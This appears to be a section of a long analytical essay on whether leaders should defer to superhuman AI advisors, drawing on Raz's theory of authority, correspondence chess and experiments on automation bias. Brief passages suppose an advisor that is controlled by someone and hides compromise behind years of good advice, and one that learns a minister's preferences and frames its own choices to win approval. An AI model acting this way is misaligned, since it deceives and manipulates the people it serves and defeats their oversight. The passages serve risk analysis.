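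David Estlund applies this to politics with what he calls the *expert/boss fallacy*. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this makes them anyone's boss. He adds that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. This second objection still applies to a superhuman AI. Its record could be beyond dispute only on questions that somebody can score, and people would still disagree about whether that record qualified it to settle the others.

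The best defence of Raz is that he never inferred authority from knowledge alone. He also required independence and knowability, and he said that even these conditions were not always sufficient. Estlund himself recognises cases where refusing to follow someone is wrong. In one, a flight attendant takes charge of the passengers after a plane crash. Her training matters, but so does the injured people's need for everyone to act together at once. For much the same reason, a minister with an hour to evacuate a valley might wrong the people there by ignoring her advisor.

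Kenneth Himma states his objection in the title of an article, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*. He rejects the normal justification thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept somebody as a pre-emptive authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. The table of 1,000 questions is a fair reply to the first objection, since a minister with those figures does have a practical reason to let the advice replace her own judgement. However, that reason disappears as soon as *p* passes the threshold, and a right to rule ought to be more stable than that. Himma's second objection is harder to dismiss, and it matters most for the citizens.

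### Whether the minister can know

Placani argues that Raz's conditions cannot provide the knowledge he requires. Showing that someone would do better by treating another person's directives as binding gives her a reason to act *as if* the person giving them were a legitimate authority, but not a reason to believe it. Philosophers call the first attitude acceptance, and a person can have either attitude without the other. Placani cites Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes that a tall ladder is stable but will not take it for granted until she has checked, because so much depends on it.

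A follower of Raz could deny the gap, since on his theory meeting the conditions makes an authority legitimate. Even if the gap is real, it does little harm in the minister's case, because she can treat the advice as settled and act on it all week without believing that the advisor has a right to her obedience. People who want AI to remain an advisor would presumably prefer her to think this way.

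Placani's objection about incomparable values is more damaging. Applying the independence condition requires comparing the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for oneself. Raz conceded that the two may be too different to compare, which would leave it "undetermined" whether a person is subject to the authority. His defenders can reply that many cases are easy, since choosing a pump for a flood barrier has little to do with self-government. But the hard cases include war, punishment and the constitution, where people most want to know whether they should follow the AI.

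She also objects that Raz never explains what he calls "right reason", although a person needs some idea of it to tell whether an authority is helping her to follow it. Pre-emption makes this worse. If the minister must not act on her own assessment of each case, she has less and less reason to make one, and so loses her means of noticing that the advice has got worse. The best reply is that people can judge an expert by results. A patient can find out which of two surgeons loses fewer patients without knowing any surgery, and a minister can compare forecasts of tax revenue with the revenue collected.

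Results are much weaker evidence about whether the advice is compromised. If one recommendation in 40 were compromised, which is the threshold for *L* = 10, a run of 120 clean ones would still happen almost 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 400, she would need a clean run of about 1,200. Both figures assume that compromise strikes at random and that she can recognise it afterwards. Somebody who controlled the advisor would do better to give excellent advice for years and wait for the decision that mattered. Past accuracy is good evidence for the 95% in the model but weak evidence about *p*, and the conclusion depends mostly on *p* when *L* is large.

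### Rules, habits and weighing

Raz allowed people to disregard a directive when it is so clearly mistaken that they can see the mistake without deliberating. Quigley thinks this leaves out the important cases, in which a directive is merely suspicious. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks for medical workers but not for the general public. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had no medical credentials, argued in the *New York Times* in March 2020 that this made little sense as advice to individuals and that worry about supplies explained it better. The agency changed its position in April. An ordinary reader could see that something was wrong with the advice and had good reason to think further, but if the advice gave her an exclusionary reason, she would not be allowed to act on what she concluded.

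Raz worried that people are biased judges of when to trust themselves. Quigley suggests handling this by requiring more confidence before someone disobeys, for example at least 75% confidence that the authority is wrong instead of 51%. This standard is very hard to meet against a superhuman advisor. On the figures above, the minister needs evidence that would by itself make her 95% sure of her answer just to reach even odds against the advisor. To reach 75% confidence, she needs evidence that would by itself make her about 98% sure. Quigley's rule would therefore allow few overrides of a sound advisor, and most of those would come from special knowledge of the case or from signs that the advisor was no longer sound.

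Quigley would replace exclusionary reasons with *habitual obedience*. A cowboy lets the herd walk along a familiar path and steps in only if something spooks it. Similarly, a person follows the law without thinking until something unusual makes her stop, and then all her reasons count. This describes a sensible minister better than Raz's theory does. But the habit must leave her alert enough to notice the unusual, which is a weakness because there is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other information shows it is wrong. Quigley accepts that a habit of obedience can become too entrenched, and says people should guard against this as much as against lawlessness.

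Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar position about belief. He considers the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace a user's own reasons, and argues that the standard objections to deferring to experts apply even more strongly to machines. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. The system also doesn't show hesitation that might warn them of an error. And if it gives a diagnosis without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning to accept it has no other reasoning to rely on.

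On Lange's *total evidence* account, the user adds the output to her own reasons instead. She defers by default, but withholds deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A fair objection is that this changes very little in practice. A minister who weighs all the evidence in the model, including her own opinion, will still follow the advisor on all 1,000 questions, because its 95% outweighs her 70%. The advice in effect pre-empts her judgement, even though she has weighed both.

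Lange's best answer is that the minister who keeps forming her own opinion can do things the other cannot. She knows when she disagrees, and so knows which 320 decisions to re-examine. She also keeps up the skill she will need if one of the four situations arises. This takes time, which ministers lack. Lange admits that his account is demanding and that few current AI systems would meet its standards for deference.

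### What the minister owes her citizens

Whether the minister should defer to the AI is a separate question from whether citizens should obey the resulting law. On Raz's theory, better advice can strengthen the government's authority. If an AI's drafting improves the ministry's safety rules, citizens have more to gain by following them, even if the AI has no authority over anyone.

The theory has trouble explaining why it matters that a minister signed the rules. Suppose the same system issued identical rules directly, with no elected official involved. Citizens would comply with their own reasons just as well by following them, so the normal justification thesis gives the same result in both cases. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and this pair of cases suggests why. Raz could appeal to the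 independence condition and say that it is more important for citizens to make the rules themselves than to have the best ones. But that reply depends entirely on a comparison that he admitted may have no answer.

Citizens who distrust the advisor are a further difficulty. Kirby finds two incompatible positions in Raz's work. In some passages, a person must be able to form a reliable belief that an authority is legitimate, so that following it remains an exercise of her own judgement. In others, a government that acts on sound principles has authority even over people who sincerely reject them. Raz tried to reconcile the two by arguing that such people could in principle come to see the justification. Kirby replies that on subjects such as abortion, long and serious inquiry has only hardened the disagreement. With an AI advisor, citizens also cannot examine a record that the ministry keeps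 private. If they must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, the government would at least have to publish how often the advice was right and how often ministers followed it.

So deference to a superhuman advisor is not obligatory in Raz's sense. The advisor gives no orders, and a minister who acts on advice because she believes it is not obeying anyone. When the answers can be checked and the risk of tampering is low, it is rational for her to follow the advice. Because she decides on other people's behalf, it may also be her duty, much as a doctor may have a duty to use a more accurate test. She owes that duty to the citizens, and they can release her from it, for example by voting for someone who promises to rely on human judgement. Where people disagree about goals, or where a compromised recommendation could do far more harm than an honest mistake, she has no general reason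 to defer, though she may still have good reason to consider the advice.

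## Correspondence chess, where players already have superhuman advice

Correspondence chess comes close to the conditions under which it is rational to follow an advisor. Every game has a definite result, and nobody has much to gain by tampering with the advice. Two players send each other one move at a time, once on postcards and now mostly through a website. They may consult chess engines, programs that analyse a position and rank the possible moves. The best engines are far stronger than any human, but only the human can submit the move.

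### The rules and the gap in strength

Under the current rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, "players must decide their own moves" (ICCF, 2026). Before deciding, they may consult any public source, including engines, books, archives of old games and endgame tablebases, which are databases of the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Except in team events, they may not discuss a game in progress with another person, even though engines give much better advice than a friend would.

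The usual time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. The federation's server records the move and the time taken, so nobody can tell whether a player spent a week thinking or copied the engine's first choice. Once seven or fewer pieces remain, a player can claim the tablebase result and stop playing, so there is almost nothing left to decide.

Players who dislike engine advice are free to ignore it, but they cannot easily avoid opponents who use it. An addition to the rules for 2026 makes explicit that every rated event must allow computers. ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists a separate division without engines among the ideas that failed to win a majority in the rules committee.

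Chess ratings give a rough idea of the gap in strength. If one player's rating is *D* points below the other's, the weaker player should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating any human has had, while lists that rate engines against each other put the strongest at around 3600. The two scales come from separate groups of players, so nobody should read the difference too exactly. But a gap of 700 points would give the human fewer than 2 points in 100 games.

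### How the wins disappeared

Correspondence championships used to produce clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by an experienced player. The federation's results in ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show how this changed. The last column below counts the top three finishers' games, each only once.

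| Final | Began | Wins by the champion | Top three's games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | 2003 | 8 of 14 | 56% |
| 24th | 2009 | 6 of 16 | 64% |
| 29th | 2015 | 3 of 16 | 84% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 0 of 15 | 100% |

(The percentages are calculated from the published scores. The leaders are the players who won games, so the share of draws across the whole field was probably higher in the first three finals.)

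The row for the 33rd final leaves out games against Aleksandr Dronov, the winner of the 29th, who died during the tournament. With those games included, Tani (2025) reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 126 of the 136 games (93%) were draws and that the other ten were wins only because Dronov died. Ten players now share the title. The 34th final began in December 2024, and 54% of its games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws according to Tani (2026), the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments and describes an ICCF event to test a scoring system that would rank some draws above others.

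Players in 2003 already had strong engines, so the trend probably reflects improvements in engines more than their arrival. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so two players with nearly perfect advice should draw nearly every time.

Results tables cannot show whether a field consists of excellent players or people copying engine moves, because the results would be the same either way. A player who finds a good idea that the engine missed may still draw, because the opponent's defence is nearly perfect too. A player who rejects the engine's first choice for a slightly worse move will usually also draw.

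### What players say they add

Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd final in 2022, thinks humans still contribute. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says it would be "daft" to take the top move arbitrarily when an engine gives several moves almost the same score. He recommends studying every grandmaster game that reached a similar structure and then following a human plan. Interviewed by Carter (2023) in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, he said that computers "remain miserable planners" over the long term when the structure is fixed, and offered his win against Osipov as a demonstration.

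A champion's account of his own methods deserves some weight, but the margins were small. *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, notes that only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. So few wins could come from better planning or from opponents' lapses. In the next final, 17 strong players had a chance to win through human planning, but none won a game on the board.

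The opening is the best place to look for a human contribution, because many first moves are about equally good. A player who wants a position in which long plans matter has to steer towards it early. But organisers can take this choice away. The federation already runs thematic tournaments, in which everyone starts from a prescribed opening. In Jouni's computer chess forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, one commenter describes a new high-level ICCF event with openings in the style of engine championships, where organisers pick unbalanced positions to avoid endless draws. If that format spreads, players will lose some of their remaining discretion because they and their engines draw too often.

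The rules also leave players to choose their engines and divide their computing time. In a 17-player final, each player has 16 games running at once. The limit of fifty days for ten moves allows an average of five days a move, so if all 16 opponents were waiting, a single computer could spend about seven and a half hours on each position. A good player would spend less time on positions with an obvious reply and more on difficult ones, or buy more hardware. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023), another forum thread, credits one finalist with a machine that can run 256 threads of calculation at once, and attributes the draws to 17 versions of Stockfish, a leading free engine, playing each other.

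Players make a real choice when they pick between moves that the engine rates as equal, and that choice shapes the character of the game. But the engine's scores determine which moves they pick from, and the choice rarely changes the result. A commenter in Uski's thread expected players to draw while playing some moves that Stockfish had not suggested but did not rate as mistakes. He thought any win would come from an opponent miscopying the engine's move.

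In chess, choosing the engine and dividing the computing time are fairly routine tasks. The question is always what to play next, so these choices affect only how good the answer is. The same tasks would carry much more power in a ministry, because a minister who decides which problems her advisor works on also decides which problems the government deals with at all.

Mill thought that people stop thinking when their thinking has no effect, and the federation's entry figures only partly support this. Tani could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, which began with 15, and expects similar trouble with the next one. But entries for the preliminary stage rose by 23% in 2026. Tani does not explain either change. Many people evidently still enjoy the game with engines, though they could enjoy it even if they had little influence on the result.

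### From centaurs to engines alone

The idea that a human and a computer together would beat either alone became popular through chess. Garry Kasparov, then the top-rated player in the world, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. One match proves little, but the computers probably cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

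People came to call such a partnership a centaur. In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method of working with machines could beat both a strong computer on its own and a strong player who used machines with a worse method.

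That was a reasonable conclusion in 2005. Engines still misjudged some kinds of position, and an amateur who ran several of them could investigate wherever their recommendations differed. But a partnership beats the engine only if the human is right more often than wrong when overriding it. The minister faced the same difficulty with an advisor that was right 95% of the time. Each improvement in engines left fewer positions where a human could correct them. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, often by giving up pieces for long-term advantages. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. Both weakened engines' reputation for poor long-term judgement, which had been the main argument for keeping a human partner.

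The championship finals are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because every entrant is a human with an engine and no engine plays alone. The federation could test it by entering a few accounts that always submit the engine's first choice, without telling the other players. If those accounts scored as well as the grandmasters, the players' contribution to the results would be close to zero.

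### Humans and AI outside chess

Researchers have made that comparison for many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes their main results:

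| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of +0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. A *g* of −0.54 means the average partnership did worse than about 71% of the results the AI achieved alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed significantly greater gains.

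The last row of the table is the most relevant to a superhuman advisor. People in a decision task had real authority to overrule the better AI, and they could have matched it by always accepting its answers. On average they did worse, so they must have rejected good answers more often than they corrected bad ones.

The finding was less certain for recent systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. Newer AI, or people's growing experience with it, may have been closing the gap.

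A much larger analysis now suggests otherwise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments but is still clearly negative.

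That second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and the results varied widely between experiments. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check, and call for larger independent audits.

The new analysis also gives some support to what chess players say about themselves. Partnerships did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, similar to a player choosing the opening and leaving the calculation to the engine. The researchers call this result exploratory because experiments with a division of labour may also have differed in other ways.

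Top correspondence players seem to have avoided the losses found in these experiments. They have days to consider each move and years of practice, and Edwards advises departing from the engine's first choice when the scores are nearly level. Experience may therefore teach people to avoid harmful overrides, but it seems to do so by limiting their overrides to cases where the choice matters little.

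### Where the comparison fails

Chess players agree that the goal is checkmate, and an engine's score estimates how much a move helps towards it. A minister deciding whether to close a rural hospital has no equivalent score. If she rejects the advice because she weighs the effects differently, nobody can count that as a mistake in the way a losing move is. The negative effect sizes also come from tasks that researchers could score, so they are not evidence that her judgement about goals would make things worse.

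Chess results are also clear, though not always quick. The 33rd championship final took almost three years, but before releasing an engine, developers can play it against another thousands of times to learn which is stronger. A government cannot test advice on a pension reform this way, so it has less reason to give up its power to override the advice.

The engine also has no sponsor with a stake in the move. Stockfish is free, anyone can read its code, and a player who distrusts it can run a different engine on the same position. Both players usually have access to the same programs, so an engine that gave bad advice would harm its users on both sides. Even if somebody corrupted a player's copy, the player would lose some games at most. An AI that advises a government, however, may come from a company that the government regulates or from a foreign state. A minister who has learned from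 chess to stop overriding good advice would be badly placed to resist if the AI's advice began to serve that company or state.

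## Experiments on how far people defer to AI advice

Most people who get advice from an AI have less time and practice than correspondence chess players. Experiments on how people respond to advice from machines seem to conflict, because some find that people follow bad advice and others find that they reject good advice.

*Automation bias* is following a machine against the available evidence, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. An AI advisor could come to rule by default if automation bias is the more common mistake among people in office, but even an excellent advisor might have little influence if algorithm aversion is more common.

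### Measuring misplaced trust

To tell sensible reliance from automation bias, an experimenter has to get a person's own answer first, then show them advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and then let them change their answer. The experimenter can then compare how often the person gives way to right advice and to wrong advice, which the overall rate of following advice doesn't show.

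The minister in the earlier example disagrees with her advisor on 320 of every 1,000 questions, and the advisor is right on 285 of those 320. The table shows three ways she could respond to the disagreements.

| | Gives way when the advisor is right (of 285) | Gives way when it is wrong (of 35) | Mistakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way at random, 240 times | 214 | 26 | 112 |
| Gives way with some judgement, 240 times | 235 | 5 | 70 |
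| Always gives way | 285 | 35 | 50 |

In the first row the minister accepts 75% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice, so she is not telling them apart. In the second she accepts 82% of the right advice and 14% of the wrong, and makes 42 fewer mistakes. She overrides the advisor 80 times in both rows, so counting overrides alone would not show the difference.

The last row is a problem for this test. A minister who always defers accepts every piece of wrong advice, which looks like the worst possible automation bias, yet she makes the fewest mistakes. She showed automation bias if she had evidence that the 35 recommendations were wrong and didn't look at it. If nothing available to her pointed to the mistakes, it was reasonable to accept the advice. An experiment can therefore detect automation bias only where participants could have found the right answer themselves, and with superhuman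 advice they often could not.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the largest of these experiments, which concerned national security, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the source either as extensively tested or as still in training, and chose at random whether the recommendation was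 right.

About 20% of people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer on its advice, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 16% of those with the most. The advice contradicted the first answer in only about half the rounds, so the share who switched when it did was roughly twice as high. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the difference between the groups as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it sensibly.

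The figures fit this account but do not establish its last part. The main measure was whether people switched, not whether switching was a mistake, so the drop to 16% could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. The study also had few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A further analysis gives the account some support. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

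People who were worse at the task were also more likely to switch after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To test for automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the visible features. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, they found that the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the young members of the public.

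The cadets also responded to how much testing the source was supposed to have had. They switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers called it extensively tested and 4.6% when they said it was still in training, while the young public barely distinguished the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may have helped. Other differences might also explain the result, since the cadets were volunteers from one course and took part three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, where guessing would give 50%. However, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against explaining the result by the cadets' skill or knowledge of AI.

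Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion about 45% of the time, far more often than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading. Each of the 702 young people had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 easier rounds included it. The published percentages are out of a similar number, 1,592, so they seem to cover all of these rounds, including those where the AI merely confirmed a correct answer. A participant who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as averse to algorithms. The counts therefore do not show that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

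In both experiments, the advice was right only about half the time, however well tested the researchers said it was. That matters most in applying the results to a superhuman advisor. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should usually keep her answer when such an advisor disagrees, because the advisor will be right in only 23% of their disagreements. An advisor that was right 95% of the time would be right in 85% of them. (Both figures assume that their mistakes are independent and that she does as well under time pressure as in practice.) The cadets' reluctance to switch served them well with the advice they were given, but with a superhuman advisor it would have led them into many avoidable mistakes. The experiment is evidence that cadets are harder to mislead, but much weaker evidence on whether they would know when to defer.

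People's sensitivity to how an AI is described could also cause trouble. In the experiment, advice labelled "extensively tested" was no better than advice without the label. A minister will often have to rely on a similar label from the company that sells the system.

A long record of good advice may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who stop finding mistakes stop looking for them. But decisions can improve even as automation bias rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advisor makes 200 mistakes and people accept 30% of them, which leads to 60 bad decisions. If its successor makes 50 mistakes and people accept 80%, there are 40 bad decisions. People are better off with the successor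 if its remaining mistakes are accidents, but worse off if somebody has planted them.

### Advice that suits the decider

Political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in a bureaucratic task. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

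In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow advice, whether from an algorithm or a human expert, when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this *selective adherence*, following advice when it agrees with what one already believed or wanted. They did not find it in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, which took place soon after the scandal over the government's automated system for policing welfare benefits. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

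Selective adherence makes it harder to judge who is really deciding. Suppose a finance minister who likes low spending accepts 90% of her advisor's recommendations to cut a budget and 30% of its recommendations to increase one. If it makes equal numbers of each, she accepts 60% overall, which looks as if she weighs each recommendation on its merits. But the quality of the advice doesn't affect which recommendations she accepts. She is still the ruler in this example, and the advisor mostly gives her respectable reasons for what she already wanted to do.

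Over time the influence could run the other way, if the advisor learned which recommendations she accepts and presented its preferred option as a spending cut. She would approve the proposal for her usual reason, but the advisor would have chosen the result. To detect this, an experimenter would have to change how well the advice suited the decider while keeping its accuracy the same, as the second experiment did with the teacher's background.

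### When people overrule machines

People sometimes reject good advice from machines, with terrible results. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

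Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Human mistakes also contributed, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. In both cases military crews were identifying aircraft, so the type of task alone cannot determine which mistake people make.

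Seeing a machine fail does seem to matter. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a system that had made a mistake, even when it was normally very reliable. Just knowing that they are dealing with a machine can also put people off. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate with or betray the other. Bots were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners learned they were playing against a bot.

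In the nine-country experiment, however, people preferred an algorithm still in training to a human analyst still in training. They preferred the human only when the researchers described both as extensively tested. A simple dislike of algorithms would not easily explain this result. People may expect a half-trained person to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine.

Algorithm aversion would also explain why, in the pooled experiments on human–AI decisions, people working with a better AI did worse than the AI alone. But those averages do not distinguish distrust of machines from overconfidence, which would lead people to reject a human's advice just as often. The aircraft experiments have the same weakness. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the system.

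### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

Experimenters show participants advice whether or not they want it, whereas in ordinary life people choose when to ask an AI, and some ask it to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

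They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves a person with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really hers, or actions that conflict with her values. A single transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these outcomes. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of moderate counts as agreement when the human chose severe.

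Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software. This pattern comes partly from the definitions, since letting the chatbot choose a programming method hardly counts as giving up a value judgement.

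In transcripts where the chatbot acted as a moral judge, users nearly always sought the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answer. Others asked for complete messages to send to a partner or a relative, and apparently sent them word for word. Some later said that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018% of conversations and of people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They regard these as minimum figures, because people who are misled may never notice, and those who do may not tell the chatbot.

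They also looked for users who treated the AI as an authority, for example by saying "you know better than me". Among conversations with the potential to disempower the user, signs of actual disempowerment were more common the more the user deferred in this way. This is a correlation, and people in trouble may be more likely both to defer and to be harmed.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average. Developers train chatbots on human preferences, so these ratings could push a chatbot towards giving verdicts instead of helping people reach their own. An office that trained its advisor on the minister's approval would run the same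 risk. However, as Sharma and colleagues note, the higher ratings might just reflect a real wish to hand over decisions.

### Surrender and persuasion

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. It differs from deciding to rely on an advisor after checking its record, although both can lead someone to accept the same answers.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people readily defer to chatbots for two reasons. A chatbot's humanlike language makes it seem able to make judgements, and people believe that it knows better than they do. The first reason alone would not be enough, since few people would ask a random stranger to calculate a dose of medicine, even though the stranger can think. The paper reports no new experiment, but it cites findings that fit the argument.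 Fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, and in one case an explanation raised people's trust even though its content was random.

They worry most about what they call the fallacy of composition, in which people see a system do one task well and assume it can do others. This is a serious risk with an advisor that is superhuman at something. A minister who has watched it forecast tax revenue correctly for five years may start to trust its view on whether to close a rural hospital, but those forecasts are no evidence that it gives the right weight to longer ambulance journeys.

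An advisor can also argue for its recommendation, which the aircraft experiments did not allow. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems had out-persuaded expert humans. If this holds for advice to governments, a decider's ability to resist a bare recommendation is a poor guide to whether she would resist one backed by arguments. Persuasion is useful when the advisor is right, because it reduces algorithm aversion. When the advisor is wrong, its arguments may change how the decider reads the evidence that should have warned her. She would then accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, and feel well informed either way.

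### Why the results differ, and who took part

Expertise explains some of the disagreement between these findings. People who are good at a task change their answers less, which helps them when the advice is poor but hurts them when it is excellent. Whether the advice suits the person deciding explains more, since the same person can seem gullible on one question and stubborn on the next.

Time pressure probably makes people lean on advice more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on decisions made with faulty algorithmic scores, cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, while having to answer to others reduced it. In the nine-country experiment, harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about 3.5 percentage points. The crew of the Vincennes, however, trusted themselves under enormous pressure. Perhaps pressure makes people fall back on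 what they already expect, and that crew expected an attack.

These experiments can't show whether high stakes make people more cautious about algorithms, as they are thought to, because the stakes were low. The aircraft appeared only in pictures, so no pilots were at risk, and the cadets' reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from top leaders. The aircraft experiments tested the general public and cadets with an average age of about 22, Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary users, and the Dutch participants were civil servants, not ministers. Horowitz and Kahn defend their choice of participants by arguing that relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft, "rather than elites working in the White House". That is fair for their purpose, but it is also a reason not to treat their percentages as estimates of how often a president would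 defer to AI. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments on mid- and late-career officers.

A few things probably carry over. A minister is usually a generalist, so on a technical question she may be like the people who could only guess, who switched most. She is also short of time. Kahn and colleagues report that the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, has let 20 people do work that took more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A commander who faces a decision every few minutes has less chance to question each one, even if he is as well trained as the cadets.

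Other features of a leader's position could reduce or increase deference. Leaders tend to be confident, and Horowitz and Kahn found that people who did well on a practice task relied less on advice. Leaders also have staff who can check a recommendation, opponents who will look for mistakes, and days to think about some questions. But they would see the advisor's record build up over years, whereas participants in the aircraft experiments saw ten rounds and never learned how reliable the advice was. It is unclear which effects would be stronger.

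A leader could also avoid automation bias and still be ruled by the advice. Yasseri and colleagues point out that a machine's output can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules. If a ministry requires staff to adopt the system's recommendation unless they justify a departure in writing, most recommendations will go through whatever the staff think of them. Experiments on one person at a screen cannot detect this effect, which contributed to the Patriot batteries' failures.

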